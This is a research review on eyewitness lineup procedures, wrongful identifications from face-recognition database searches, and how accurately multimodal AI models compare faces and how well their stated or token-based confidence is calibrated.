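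A second test with the same suspect adds little, because the witness may now be remembering the suspect's photograph from the first test instead of the crime. The US Supreme Court described this danger in 1968 in *Simmons v. United States*. Pointing out the defendant in court is an especially bad repeat test, because there are no fillers and everyone can see whom the prosecution has accused.

### Evidence before the lineup

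The 2020 recommendations ask police to have "evidence-based grounds" for suspecting a person of the specific crime, and to write down those grounds before showing the person to a witness. A hunch, a baseless anonymous tip or an address near the scene isn't enough. In a 2011 survey cited by the National Academies, a significant share of American officers thought they needed no evidence, or little more than a hunch.

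This rule works by raising the base rate, the share of suspects who are guilty, rather than by making witnesses better or more cautious. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, people who saw all six faces at once identified 64% of the guilty suspects and an estimated 6.8% of the innocent ones. Suppose real witnesses do the same in 1,000 lineups, and 35% of the suspects are guilty, as the Houston model estimated. They would make about 225 correct identifications and 44 false ones. If the police left out 500 of the 650 innocent suspects for lack of evidence, witnesses would make the same 225 correct identifications but 10 false ones.

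The rule would also keep some guilty suspects out of lineups. But the police could still show these suspects to a witness if they found evidence later, whereas an innocent person can't easily undo a mistaken identification. It is less clear whether a match from a face search should count as evidence, because the search selects people who resemble the culprit.

### The sequential lineup

Police traditionally showed witnesses all the photographs at once, in what psychologists call a simultaneous lineup. Lindsay and Wells thought this encouraged witnesses to compare the faces with each other and pick the closest match, even if it was a poor one. In 1985 they proposed showing the faces one at a time. The witness had to accept or reject each one before seeing the next, couldn't go back, and didn't know how many there would be.

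In their first results, false identifications fell from 43% to 17% with the sequential lineup, while correct identifications fell only from 58% to 50%. Researchers at the time usually divided the correct rate by the false rate, and this ratio more than doubled, from 1.3 to 2.9. Many police forces adopted the sequential lineup as a result. In the survey by Amendola and colleagues, 61% of agencies used it, 24% used the simultaneous lineup and 13% allowed either.

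The diagnosticity ratio, which is the rate at which witnesses identify guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they identify innocent ones, is misleading because it goes up whenever witnesses become stricter. For a witness who judges a single face with a $d'$ of 2, moving the decision criterion from 1 to 2 raises the ratio from 5 to 22, though the witness is no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

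Stricter witnesses may not fully explain the 1985 results. A rough calculation that treats the suspect's face as if the witness had judged it alone puts $d'$ at about 0.4 for the simultaneous lineup and 0.95 for the sequential one, which would be a real improvement in discrimination. But in 2012 Mickes and colleagues made the first comparison using ROC analysis and were surprised to find that the simultaneous lineup was better. Some later experiments have found no difference, but Wixted and Mickes report that every significant difference has favoured the simultaneous lineup.

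In Houston, the estimated $d'$ was 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. Witnesses confidently chose the suspect in 49 of 187 simultaneous lineups and 22 of 161 sequential ones. The difference in $d'$ was smaller in Ayala and colleagues' much larger experiment, where it was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. The next table gives the percentages of guilty and innocent suspects whom participants identified in that experiment, at different minimum levels of confidence.

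| Identifications counted | Simultaneous: guilty | Simultaneous: innocent | Sequential: guilty | Sequential: innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 29.8% | 0.7% | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| High or medium | 45.5% | 2.1% | 40.4% | 3.0% |
| All | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.8% | 7.0% |

In every row, witnesses identified the culprit more often with the simultaneous lineup and did not make more false identifications. Diagnostic feature detection can explain this result, because a witness who sees all the faces together can more easily tell which features they share.

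Supporters of the sequential lineup, including Nancy Steblay and her colleagues, have long argued that it protects innocent people. In the 1985 experiment, it spared 26 innocent suspects in every 100 and missed only 8 more guilty ones. If a false identification does much more harm than a missed culprit, that result favors the sequential lineup even if it merely makes witnesses stricter. But police can get the same effect from a simultaneous lineup by disregarding low-confidence identifications. And in Ayala and colleagues' experiment, the sequential lineup gave innocent suspects no extra protection to justify the missed culprits.

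A better defence is that the newer studies tested a different procedure. In laboratory experiments, a sequential lineup often ends as soon as the witness picks someone. In the Houston study and Ayala and colleagues' experiment, witnesses saw every photograph even after choosing one. Most police forces do the same, so the results apply to current practice, but they don't show how well the original version works. The critics' evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. The National Academies took their summary of the experiments from a review by Wixted and Mickes.

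The National Research Council declined to endorse either simultaneous or sequential lineups in 2014, and *Eyewitness Identification*, guidance from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, accepts both. Police have little reason to choose the sequential format to protect innocent suspects. In Ayala and colleagues' experiment, the simultaneous format raised the share of culprits identified by about nine percentage points and hardly affected false identifications. Making lineups fair is more urgent than switching formats. In Colloff and colleagues' experiment, people were four times as likely to identify an innocent suspect if he stood out in the lineup.

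## What goes wrong when a database search supplies the suspect?

A fair lineup protects an innocent suspect because he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. Detectives can usually meet that condition if they suspected him because of his car or his phone records. But a face search finds the people in a database who look most like a picture of the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, the police may show the witness an innocent person whom the software picked because he looks like the culprit. Several of the wrongful arrests described earlier followed this pattern.

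### How a search ranks faces

Face-recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls a template and engineers often call a vector. The programs tested in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) convert a 112-by-112-pixel face image into 512 numbers. Developers train these programs so that the vectors for two photographs of the same person point in nearly the same direction.

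The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each face had two numbers instead of 512, the faces (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Each algorithm has its own scale, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a US government evaluation, warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable.

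A search sorts the gallery by this score, so some photograph always comes first, even if the person in the probe isn't in it. A system can set a minimum score and return nothing below it, but NIST describes an "investigation" mode in which the minimum is zero and a human has to judge the candidates. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) say in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that they know of no standard for deciding whether the person is in the gallery.

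### Why larger galleries produce better lookalikes

The expected number of false matches in a search grows with the gallery. It is $Nf$, where $f$ is the false match rate and $N$ is the number of photographs of other people. Testers often set commercial algorithms to make one false match per million comparisons, according to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. At that rate, the expected number for a gallery of 49 million photographs, like the one in Michigan, is 49.

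This average holds even if the comparisons aren't independent, as long as $f$ is right for this probe and this gallery. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one false match assumes independence. Real comparisons aren't independent, because a gallery contains brothers and repeated photographs of the same person, and a blurred probe can resemble many people at once. So one search might produce hundreds of false matches and another none.

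A stricter threshold reduces $f$, but the police would need an $f$ of about one in 4.9 billion to expect only one false match per 100 searches of that gallery. A threshold that strict would also reject many genuine matches, especially from poor images.

The best score among strangers also rises with the size of the gallery. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) compared the scores of ordinary pairs of strangers with the scores of the highest-scoring stranger for each probe. The second set was centred higher, as one would expect when each score is the maximum of many.

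If strangers' scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest one typically lies 3.0 standard deviations above the average in a gallery of 500, 3.6 in one of 5,000, 4.0 in one of 24,000 and 5.6 in one of 49 million. The culprit's photograph scores the same regardless of the gallery's size. If it scores 5 standard deviations above the average stranger, it would usually rank first among 24,000 strangers but usually rank below at least one stranger among 49 million.

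Gallery size matters less when the photographs are good and the person being searched for is in the gallery. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a NIST test in which leading algorithms searched 1.6 million mugshots. Depending on the algorithm, the right person appeared in the top ten for 80% to 97% of probes, and gallery size usually had only a modest effect.

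### Putting the lookalike in a lineup

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how gallery size affects the lineup that follows a search. They used police booking photographs of African-American men and recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. For each target, a face-recognition program searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, none showing the target. The top result of each search was the lookalike, the most similar image of someone else.

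The students first learned the target's face. The researchers gave them one photograph of him and asked them to sort eight more into two piles, four of him and four of other men. They couldn't continue until they had sorted all eight correctly, which typically took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break they saw six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each was the target. Five were fillers, which stayed the same for a given target, and the sixth was either the target or one of his lookalikes. Each student did this for six targets.

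Lookalikes from larger galleries were more similar to the target, with average cosine scores of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.41, but their similarity to the fillers hardly changed. The next table shows whom the students chose, with lineup counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Sixth photograph | Lineups | Chose that person | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
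| Lookalike from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, students picked the lookalike more than twice as often, and correct rejections fell from about 60% to 37.5%. If mistaken choices had fallen evenly on all six faces, the lookalike would have received 17% of them. Lookalikes from the two smaller galleries received 20%, which is close to fair, but those from the largest received 32%. The usual estimate of how often witnesses pick an innocent suspect is one-sixth of all mistaken choices, which would be only about half the true figure for such a lineup.

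The largest gallery supplied only six lookalikes, each seen by about 17 students, because only the second of two rounds of testing used it. One or two unusually close resemblances could therefore have had a large effect on the result. The statistical tests also treated all 622 lineups as separate observations, although each student contributed several, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

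The filler choices are another reason for caution. They rose by 10 percentage points between the smallest gallery and the largest, and account for almost half of the drop in correct rejections. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but a better lookalike should reduce filler choices. The second round replaced two of the six targets. Its targets may have been harder, or its students more willing to choose. Comparing the galleries within that round alone would help to show whether these differences explain the increase.

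All of the faces belonged to one demographic group, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the effect is the same for other groups. Using one group also made the galleries effectively larger than their size suggests, because search accuracy depends mostly on how many people of the culprit's own group a gallery contains. For example, doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

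Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be considerably larger in police databases, since Michigan's gallery was about 2,000 times the size of their largest. This is plausible because the best stranger's score rises with gallery size. But results hardly differed between the galleries of 500 and 5,000, so the experiment doesn't establish a steady trend to extrapolate.

Real witnesses also differ from these students, who studied several photographs of a man and saw the lineup a minute later. Many students relied heavily on hair, and some rejected photographs of the target during the sorting task because his hairstyle had changed. A witness who relies on hair may reject a lookalike whose hair is different, or pick one whose hair matches the culprit's.

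### Were students surer of the lookalike?

Argueta and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. On a ten-point scale, students who picked someone from a lineup without the target gave an average confidence of 5.80 with the gallery of 500, 5.44 with 5,000 and 6.18 with 24,000. Confidence didn't rise steadily with gallery size. It was significantly higher with 24,000 than with 5,000 (p = .012), but not significantly higher than with 500 (p = .205). The one significant difference would no longer be significant after a standard correction for all six pairs of conditions.

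A bigger problem is that these averages include the students who picked fillers. With the largest gallery, fillers made up 44 of the 65 choices, so the 6.18 mostly reflects confidence in fillers. The average could have risen even if nobody was any surer about the lookalike, or students could have been very sure about him and much less sure about the fillers. To answer the question, we would need the confidence of only the 21 students who chose him.

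Students who picked someone when the target was present reported an average confidence of 7.46, well above any other group, so confidence was still somewhat informative. It was almost uninformative when they picked nobody, averaging 6.81 when they had missed the target and between 6.77 and 7.00 when they had correctly rejected the lineup.

### How much a witness's choice adds

A detective with a search result and a witness who picks the same man may think he has two pieces of evidence. How much the second one adds depends on how many times as likely witnesses are to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, since the odds of guilt are multiplied by that ratio. In Argueta and colleagues' experiment, the ratio was 54.9/8.2, or about 6.7, with the smallest gallery, and 54.9/20.2, or about 2.7, with the largest. Suppose the odds of guilt were even before the lineup. A choice of the suspect would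 raise the probability to 87% with the smallest gallery but only 73% with the largest. If the probability had been 10%, because the culprit probably wasn't in the database, it would rise to 43% or 23%. (These are rough figures, since the students who saw the target and those who saw the best lookalikes had partly different faces to judge.)

The witness adds so little because the search has already selected the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, as in Dillon's case. Garvie (2023) points out that the algorithm and the officer running the search, much like an eyewitness, select a match from an array of photographs. A witness who then picks the same face has largely repeated that judgment from memory.

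Still, a witness may know things the camera didn't record. Someone who saw the culprit close up could notice that the suspect's nose or jaw is wrong, even if the probe was too blurred to show either. In the experiment, witnesses didn't pick the suspect in 45% of lineups with the target and 80% of those with a lookalike from the largest gallery, so a witness not picking the suspect should roughly halve the odds of guilt.

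Fingerprints or a payment record would add more evidence than another comparison of faces, because looking like the culprit doesn't make an innocent man's fingerprints or payments more likely to match. Indiana now requires some evidence beyond the database search before police may put a suspect found that way in a lineup.

### Examiners and candidate lists

White and colleagues tested how well people review candidate lists from software that the Australian passport office used to detect fraud. For each applicant's photograph, the software picked the eight most similar faces from over a million passports. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

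Untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time, and passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work did no better, at 48.1%. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%, mainly because they chose fewer wrong people, though they missed the right person about as often as everyone else. Years in the job made no difference, and individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%. An employer would therefore learn more from testing its examiners than from asking how long they had worked there.

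Some of the errors came from ageing, since the two pictures of an adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain why people so often picked someone when the applicant wasn't on the list. White and colleagues blame the size of the database, which let the software find strangers who were easy to mistake for the applicant. Participants also made more mistakes with white applicants, which fits this explanation because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders were potential lookalikes for them. However, the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and they say the cause is uncertain.

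Long lists make the task harder still. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that with 100 candidates, inexperienced and experienced reviewers made more false identifications, found the right person less often, and were slower and less confident than with shorter lists. Accurate answers tended to come quickly. When reviewers didn't find a match at once, they guessed, often wrongly. Eyewitnesses show a similar pattern, which suggests that an examiner who chooses a face after a long search of a long list deserves less trust.

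A better search algorithm doesn't necessarily help the examiner. Clothier and colleagues compared older and newer programs in a 2024 study that Argueta and colleagues describe. The newer programs listed strangers who looked more like the person being sought, so examiners were worse both at finding the right person and at noticing when he wasn't on the list.

The whole system doesn't necessarily get worse at finding culprits, because a better program also puts the right person on the list more often. Suppose an old program lists the culprit in 80% of searches and a new one lists him in 97%. If the examiner then finds him on the old program's list 70% of the time and on the new one's 60% of the time (these two rates are invented), the overall success rates are almost the same, at 56% and 58%. But if the culprit isn't in the gallery, neither program can list him, and the new one shows the examiner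 strangers who are easier to mistake for him.

People also struggle to correct a machine once they know its answer. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants decided whether pairs of faces matched, with advice from a simulated face recognition program. They often accepted its mistakes, even on pairs that over 89% of people get right without help, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people were generally less accurate when a pair carried a wrong label than when the label gave no answer. Both studies used single pairs, but an examiner who sees candidates ranked by score gets similar advice.

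### Detecting that nobody in the gallery matches

Bhatta and colleagues developed a way to check whether the top candidate is the person in the probe, using the candidate's other photographs. If he is, those photographs should also rank near the top. A stranger may come first because of a chance similarity in expression, beard or lighting, which his other photographs probably don't share. For example, ranks of 2, 3 and 6 for the other photographs would suggest a genuine match, while 400, 2,300 and 9,000 would suggest a stranger.

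They trained a small neural network to make this judgment from the ranks of three additional photographs. Each probe went through two searches, one with the person's photographs in the gallery and one without them, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy for African-American men with AdaFace, a program designed to handle poor images.

| Method | Clear probe | Blurred | Low resolution |
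|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of other photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| Fixed score threshold | 71.4% | 72.5% | 71.6% |

The method depends on a good face-recognition program. With FaceNet, an older program, accuracy for the same group fell from 93.5% on clear images to 54.1% on low-resolution ones, and for women it fell to exactly 50%.

The 71% seems to reflect a badly placed threshold, so the comparison with a threshold is less impressive than it looks. In later experiments by Pangelinan and colleagues, also with AdaFace, a threshold tuned on clear photographs was right more than 99% of the time on such photographs. But on low-resolution faces, with only about 5 pixels between the eyes, it accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. The best threshold for those faces was about 0.32, compared with about 0.49 for clear photographs, and police can't know in advance which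 value a new image needs. Bhatta and colleagues' method partly has the same problem, because they trained a separate network for each demographic group and each kind of image damage.

It also needs at least one more photograph of the top candidate. The gallery held both an expired and a current licence photograph of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after the Michigan search. Merino and colleagues report that the expired one came ninth on one algorithm's list of 243, while the current one didn't make the list. Neither appeared on the second algorithm's list. The analyst still named him as the lead. With a probe that poor, a missing photograph doesn't prove that Williams was the wrong man, but the analyst could have noticed this warning sign without any new software.

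Pangelinan and colleagues tested an alternative that works with a single photograph per person. Ten copies of AdaFace search the same gallery, and the system reports a match only if all ten rank the same person first. It was right about 97% of the time on clear images and 63% to 72% of the time on the most degraded ones. Most errors on the degraded images were missed matches, which are safer than false matches when a search could lead to an arrest. On those images, the system still rejected 97% to 98% of probes whose subject wasn't in the gallery, but it recognised only 28% to 46% of those whose subject was.

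When the person sought was in the gallery and all ten copies agreed, they were right in at least 97% of cases, even with the worst images. But when that person wasn't in the gallery, the copies still agreed on a stranger in about 6% of searches with clear images and one photograph per person. At that rate, if the culprit were in the gallery in only one search in ten, about a third of the unanimous results would be wrong.

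The ten copies aren't independent either, because they have the same design and training data and differ only in the random numbers from which their training started. In a larger gallery, one very close lookalike could come first in all ten searches. The largest gallery in these tests held about 52,000 photographs, roughly a thousandth of Michigan's, so nobody yet knows how often that would happen in a police search.

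## How well do multimodal models identify people and objects, and do they know when they are wrong?

In published tests, general multimodal models compare faces much less accurately than dedicated face recognition programs, though few of those tests cover recent models. On simple visual questions, the newest models are usually but not consistently right. Most models' confidence is also higher than their accuracy justifies, by an amount that depends on the model and on how the tester measures confidence.

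### Comparing two faces

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave pairs of photographs to 27 openly available models and asked, "Are these two images of the same person?" Half of the pairs showed the same person. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the best average of the 27, with a program built for face recognition.

| Photographs | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated program |
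|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Both from the front | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| One from the front, one in profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Very different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| About 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.1% | 97.3% |

Qwen2-VL-7B made about seven times as many mistakes as the dedicated program and had the most difficulty with ageing. Nine of the 27 models averaged within one point of 50%, which is what a model scores by giving the same answer to every pair.

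These models are well behind the current ones, so the results may be a poor guide to what the best models can do now. But newer and larger models weren't always better. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is from a later generation and has over four times as many parameters, yet it averaged only 70.3%.

A yes-or-no test also mixes discriminability with the decision criterion. A model that says "yes" only when the match is very strong will miss many true matches and score badly, even if it can tell people apart well. This may explain why two studies got different results for FaceLLM-8B, which its developers trained specifically on faces. In Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's test of four demographic groups, it did slightly worse than the best general models. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (a later study listed under the same title),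 found that it did much better than general models on the same photographs. They removed the effect of a badly placed criterion by using measures such as the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

Accuracy also differs between demographic groups. Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 76.7% of pairs of white faces, 68.4% of Indian faces, 65.6% of Asian faces and 60.4% of African faces. The dedicated program scored between 97.7% and 99.3% for every group. In relative terms its gap was actually wider, with over three times as many errors on Asian faces as on white ones, but so few errors in total that the difference was only 1.6 percentage points. (Its scores may be flattering, because its training photographs and the test photographs came from the same collection. A version trained on synthetic faces averaged 83.4%, still well above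 any general model.)

Öztürk and colleagues found that the groups with the most errors varied with the model and the test, and weren't the ones usually reported for dedicated programs. They also warn that a model can look fair because it does similarly poorly for every group. For example, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B scored between 51% and 57% for every group in the earlier test, which is close to guessing.

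Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel couldn't test commercial models because of the licences on the photographs. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 face pairs from a difficult set with extreme poses. A commercial face recognition program accepted 99.69% of the true matches and rejected every false one. GPT-4o was right on only 69.0% of the true matches and 76.9% of the false ones, even though it had similarity scores from dedicated programs.

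When the models were also told what dedicated face-comparison programs had decided, GPT-4o rejected 98.6% of the false matches but accepted only 75.1% of the true ones. Gemini accepted 95.9% of the true matches but also 6.1% of the false ones. At that rate, a robot checking faces at a door would let in about one impostor in 16. An agent that needs to verify a face should therefore use a dedicated program, and its designer shouldn't assume that a general model will improve on the result.

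### Picking out a particular object

Some newer models do quite well at finding one object among similar ones. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) gave eight models a description of a dog, a basket or an abstract shape and asked them to pick the matching picture from a set of 12 to 18. The descriptions came from conversations in which people had successfully done the same task.

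| | Full description | No description, yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 21.6% |

Guessing would be correct 6% to 8% of the time. In their best settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.8 percentage points below people and GPT-5.5 scored 25.3 points below. The true gaps are probably smaller, because Wang and Rambow kept only conversations in which people had done well. Most of GPT-5.5's gap also came from the abstract shapes, which an agent running errands is unlikely to encounter.

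The second column matters for agents because people often give vague instructions. If someone says "bring me the basket" and there are 13 baskets, the agent has to work out what to ask. Every model did worse when it had to find out everything by asking, even though it asked the most questions in that setting.

The models reported lower confidence when they had less information, but usually not low enough. Across models and settings, calibration error was almost always higher when accuracy was lower (rank correlation −0.96), as one would expect if confidence falls much less than accuracy does. The models rarely changed a choice. GPT-5.4 did so six times and was wrong each time, yet its confidence rose by an average of 11 points.

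Neither these tests nor the face tests cover particular buildings or products on a shelf. Wang and Rambow also used photographs of faces, but each set showed one person with 12 expressions, so it tested descriptions of expressions rather than identity.

### Right once, but not every time

In the most recent evidence, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of the five scored 92.4% under this stricter standard, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

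Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. This is a concern for identification because a model can't use reasoning to recover a detail it misread in the picture.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail on simple questions in general. It is better evidence of how consistently models answer. A robot that recognises a mug correctly in a demonstration may fail when someone moves the mug or words the request differently, so testers need to repeat the same identification many times.

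### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether the person at a counter is Ana, Bea or Cleo, and its model picks Ana. A tester can measure the model's confidence in three ways, which may give three different numbers.

The first is to look at token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $z_k$ is the logarithm of the probability of the token for option $k$, the confidence in that option is

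$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Ana", 0.10 to "Bea" and 0.05 to "Cleo", with the other 0.05 spread over irrelevant words. Its confidence in Ana, among the three names, is 0.80/0.95, or 84%. For a longer answer, the tester can take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, this is 0.71.

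Token probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. A model might be highly confident that an object is a drinking vessel but split its probability between "mug" and "cup", so that neither word gets a high probability.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage. It might reply "Ana, 95% sure". This works even if the developer hides the token probabilities, but the 95% is also generated text, and the tester still has to check its calibration.

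The last method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its word choice. If it answers "Ana" six times out of ten, "Bea" three times and "Cleo" once, the agreement is 60%. This measures meaning better than token probabilities do if the tester counts "mug" and "cup" as the same answer. But it takes ten times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will show 100% agreement.

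### How well calibrated is stated confidence?

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of ten models on several kinds of questions. The table shows six of the models. The first two columns of numbers are for short factual questions about images, and the last is for university-level questions with pictures.

| Model | Accuracy, factual questions | ECE, factual questions | ECE, university-level questions |
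|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.6% | 8.5 points | 4.7 points |
| o4-mini | 66.5% | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| o1 | 70.6% | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1% | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6% | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 44.0% | 40.2 | 38.7 |

Overconfidence isn't inevitable. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had almost the same accuracy on the factual questions, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large. Xuan and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini, which can work with the image while they reason, were generally the best calibrated. But good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another, since even o3 had a calibration error of 24.2 points on one set of mathematics questions.

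### Which signal works best?

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares token probabilities with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions about images. Besides ECE, it reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The table covers two of the paper's six tests, MMBench and the harder MMStar.

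| Model and test | ECE: token | ECE: stated | ECE: combined | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated | AUROC: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 91.3% | 69.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 74.0% | 59.0% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4 | 37.6 | 2.2 | 90.4% | 45.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 12.3 | 29.3 | 8.7 | 68.3% | 43.9% | 67.4% |

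GPT-4o's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than its token probabilities, but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities would be more useful to an agent deciding which identifications to act on, since recalibration can correct their calibration error. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence was misleading, because it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

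The "combined" columns show a repair. Dang and colleagues feed five numbers into a formula that they fit to questions with known answers. These are the two confidences, how closely they agree, the top option's lead over the second, and how concentrated the token probabilities are. The formula is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j\phi_j)}}, \qquad w_j\ge 0,$$

where $\phi_j$ are the five numbers and $w_j$ their weights. They then adjust $b$ until the average confidence equals the model's accuracy. This greatly reduced the ECE but left AUROC about the same as for token probabilities alone. The repair makes the numbers more honest without making the model any better at noticing its mistakes. It also needs a new adjustment whenever accuracy changes, as it might when an agent moves from a tidy warehouse to a crowded street.

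Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared all three signals on three older models. They reduced each signal to a label, "confident" or "not confident", and counted how often the label matched whether the answer was right. The next table shows the results for questions about everyday photographs.

| Model | Says whether it is certain | States a probability, with a tuned threshold | Token probabilities | Agreement over ten answers |
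|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.4% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.4% | 61.4% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 28.2% | 60.6% | 62.8% | 64.6% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that token probabilities and agreement are more reliable than stated confidence. Part of that advantage comes from tuning, because they chose thresholds for those two signals using separate questions with known answers but did not do so for the stated confidence in the first column. With a tuned threshold, DeepSeek-VL2's stated probability did nearly as well as the other signals.

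This measure can also give a high score to a model that doubts everything. When the researchers told LLaVA "I don't think your answer is right", it withdrew every answer. This scored 90.0% on one difficult test, because nearly all of LLaVA's answers were wrong. Agreement scored 89.8% on the same test, so it was no better than withdrawing every answer. On the everyday photographs, agreement scored 70.8% and withdrawing every answer scored only 58.0%, so agreement was a real improvement there.

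The timing of the confidence question also makes a large difference. On the difficult test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was confident and wrong on 13.5% of questions when it gave its answer and confidence together, but on 67.1% when the researchers asked for its confidence in a second message. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treats its own earlier answer as evidence. A second question seems to have been enough to inflate the model's confidence, without the remarks from other people that can inflate a witness's.

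### Why are models overconfident?

The best-supported explanation is that a model's confidence barely falls when the image gets worse. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues gradually added noise to the part of a picture that a model needed to answer a question. Accuracy fell sharply, but the model's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, hardly changed. People made a similar mistake in the blurred-face experiment described earlier.

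A model's stated confidence may also depend little on the reasoning before it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B solve mathematics problems that included pictures. They replaced its description of the picture, its reasoning or its final answer with a different version, and checked whether its confidence changed. They repeated this with VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the same model trained further to improve its calibration. The table shows how often confidence stayed almost the same.

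| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The last row is the most worrying, since two different answers to the same problem can't both be 90% likely. Confidence also didn't consistently fall after the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence changed by no more than two points in 78.5% of such cases.

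The calibration training made confidence less responsive to the model's own work, yet a larger model with the same training had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 8.1 points. A model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of problem, without checking its particular answer. Its confidence would then be well calibrated on average but wouldn't indicate that a particular identification was wrong.

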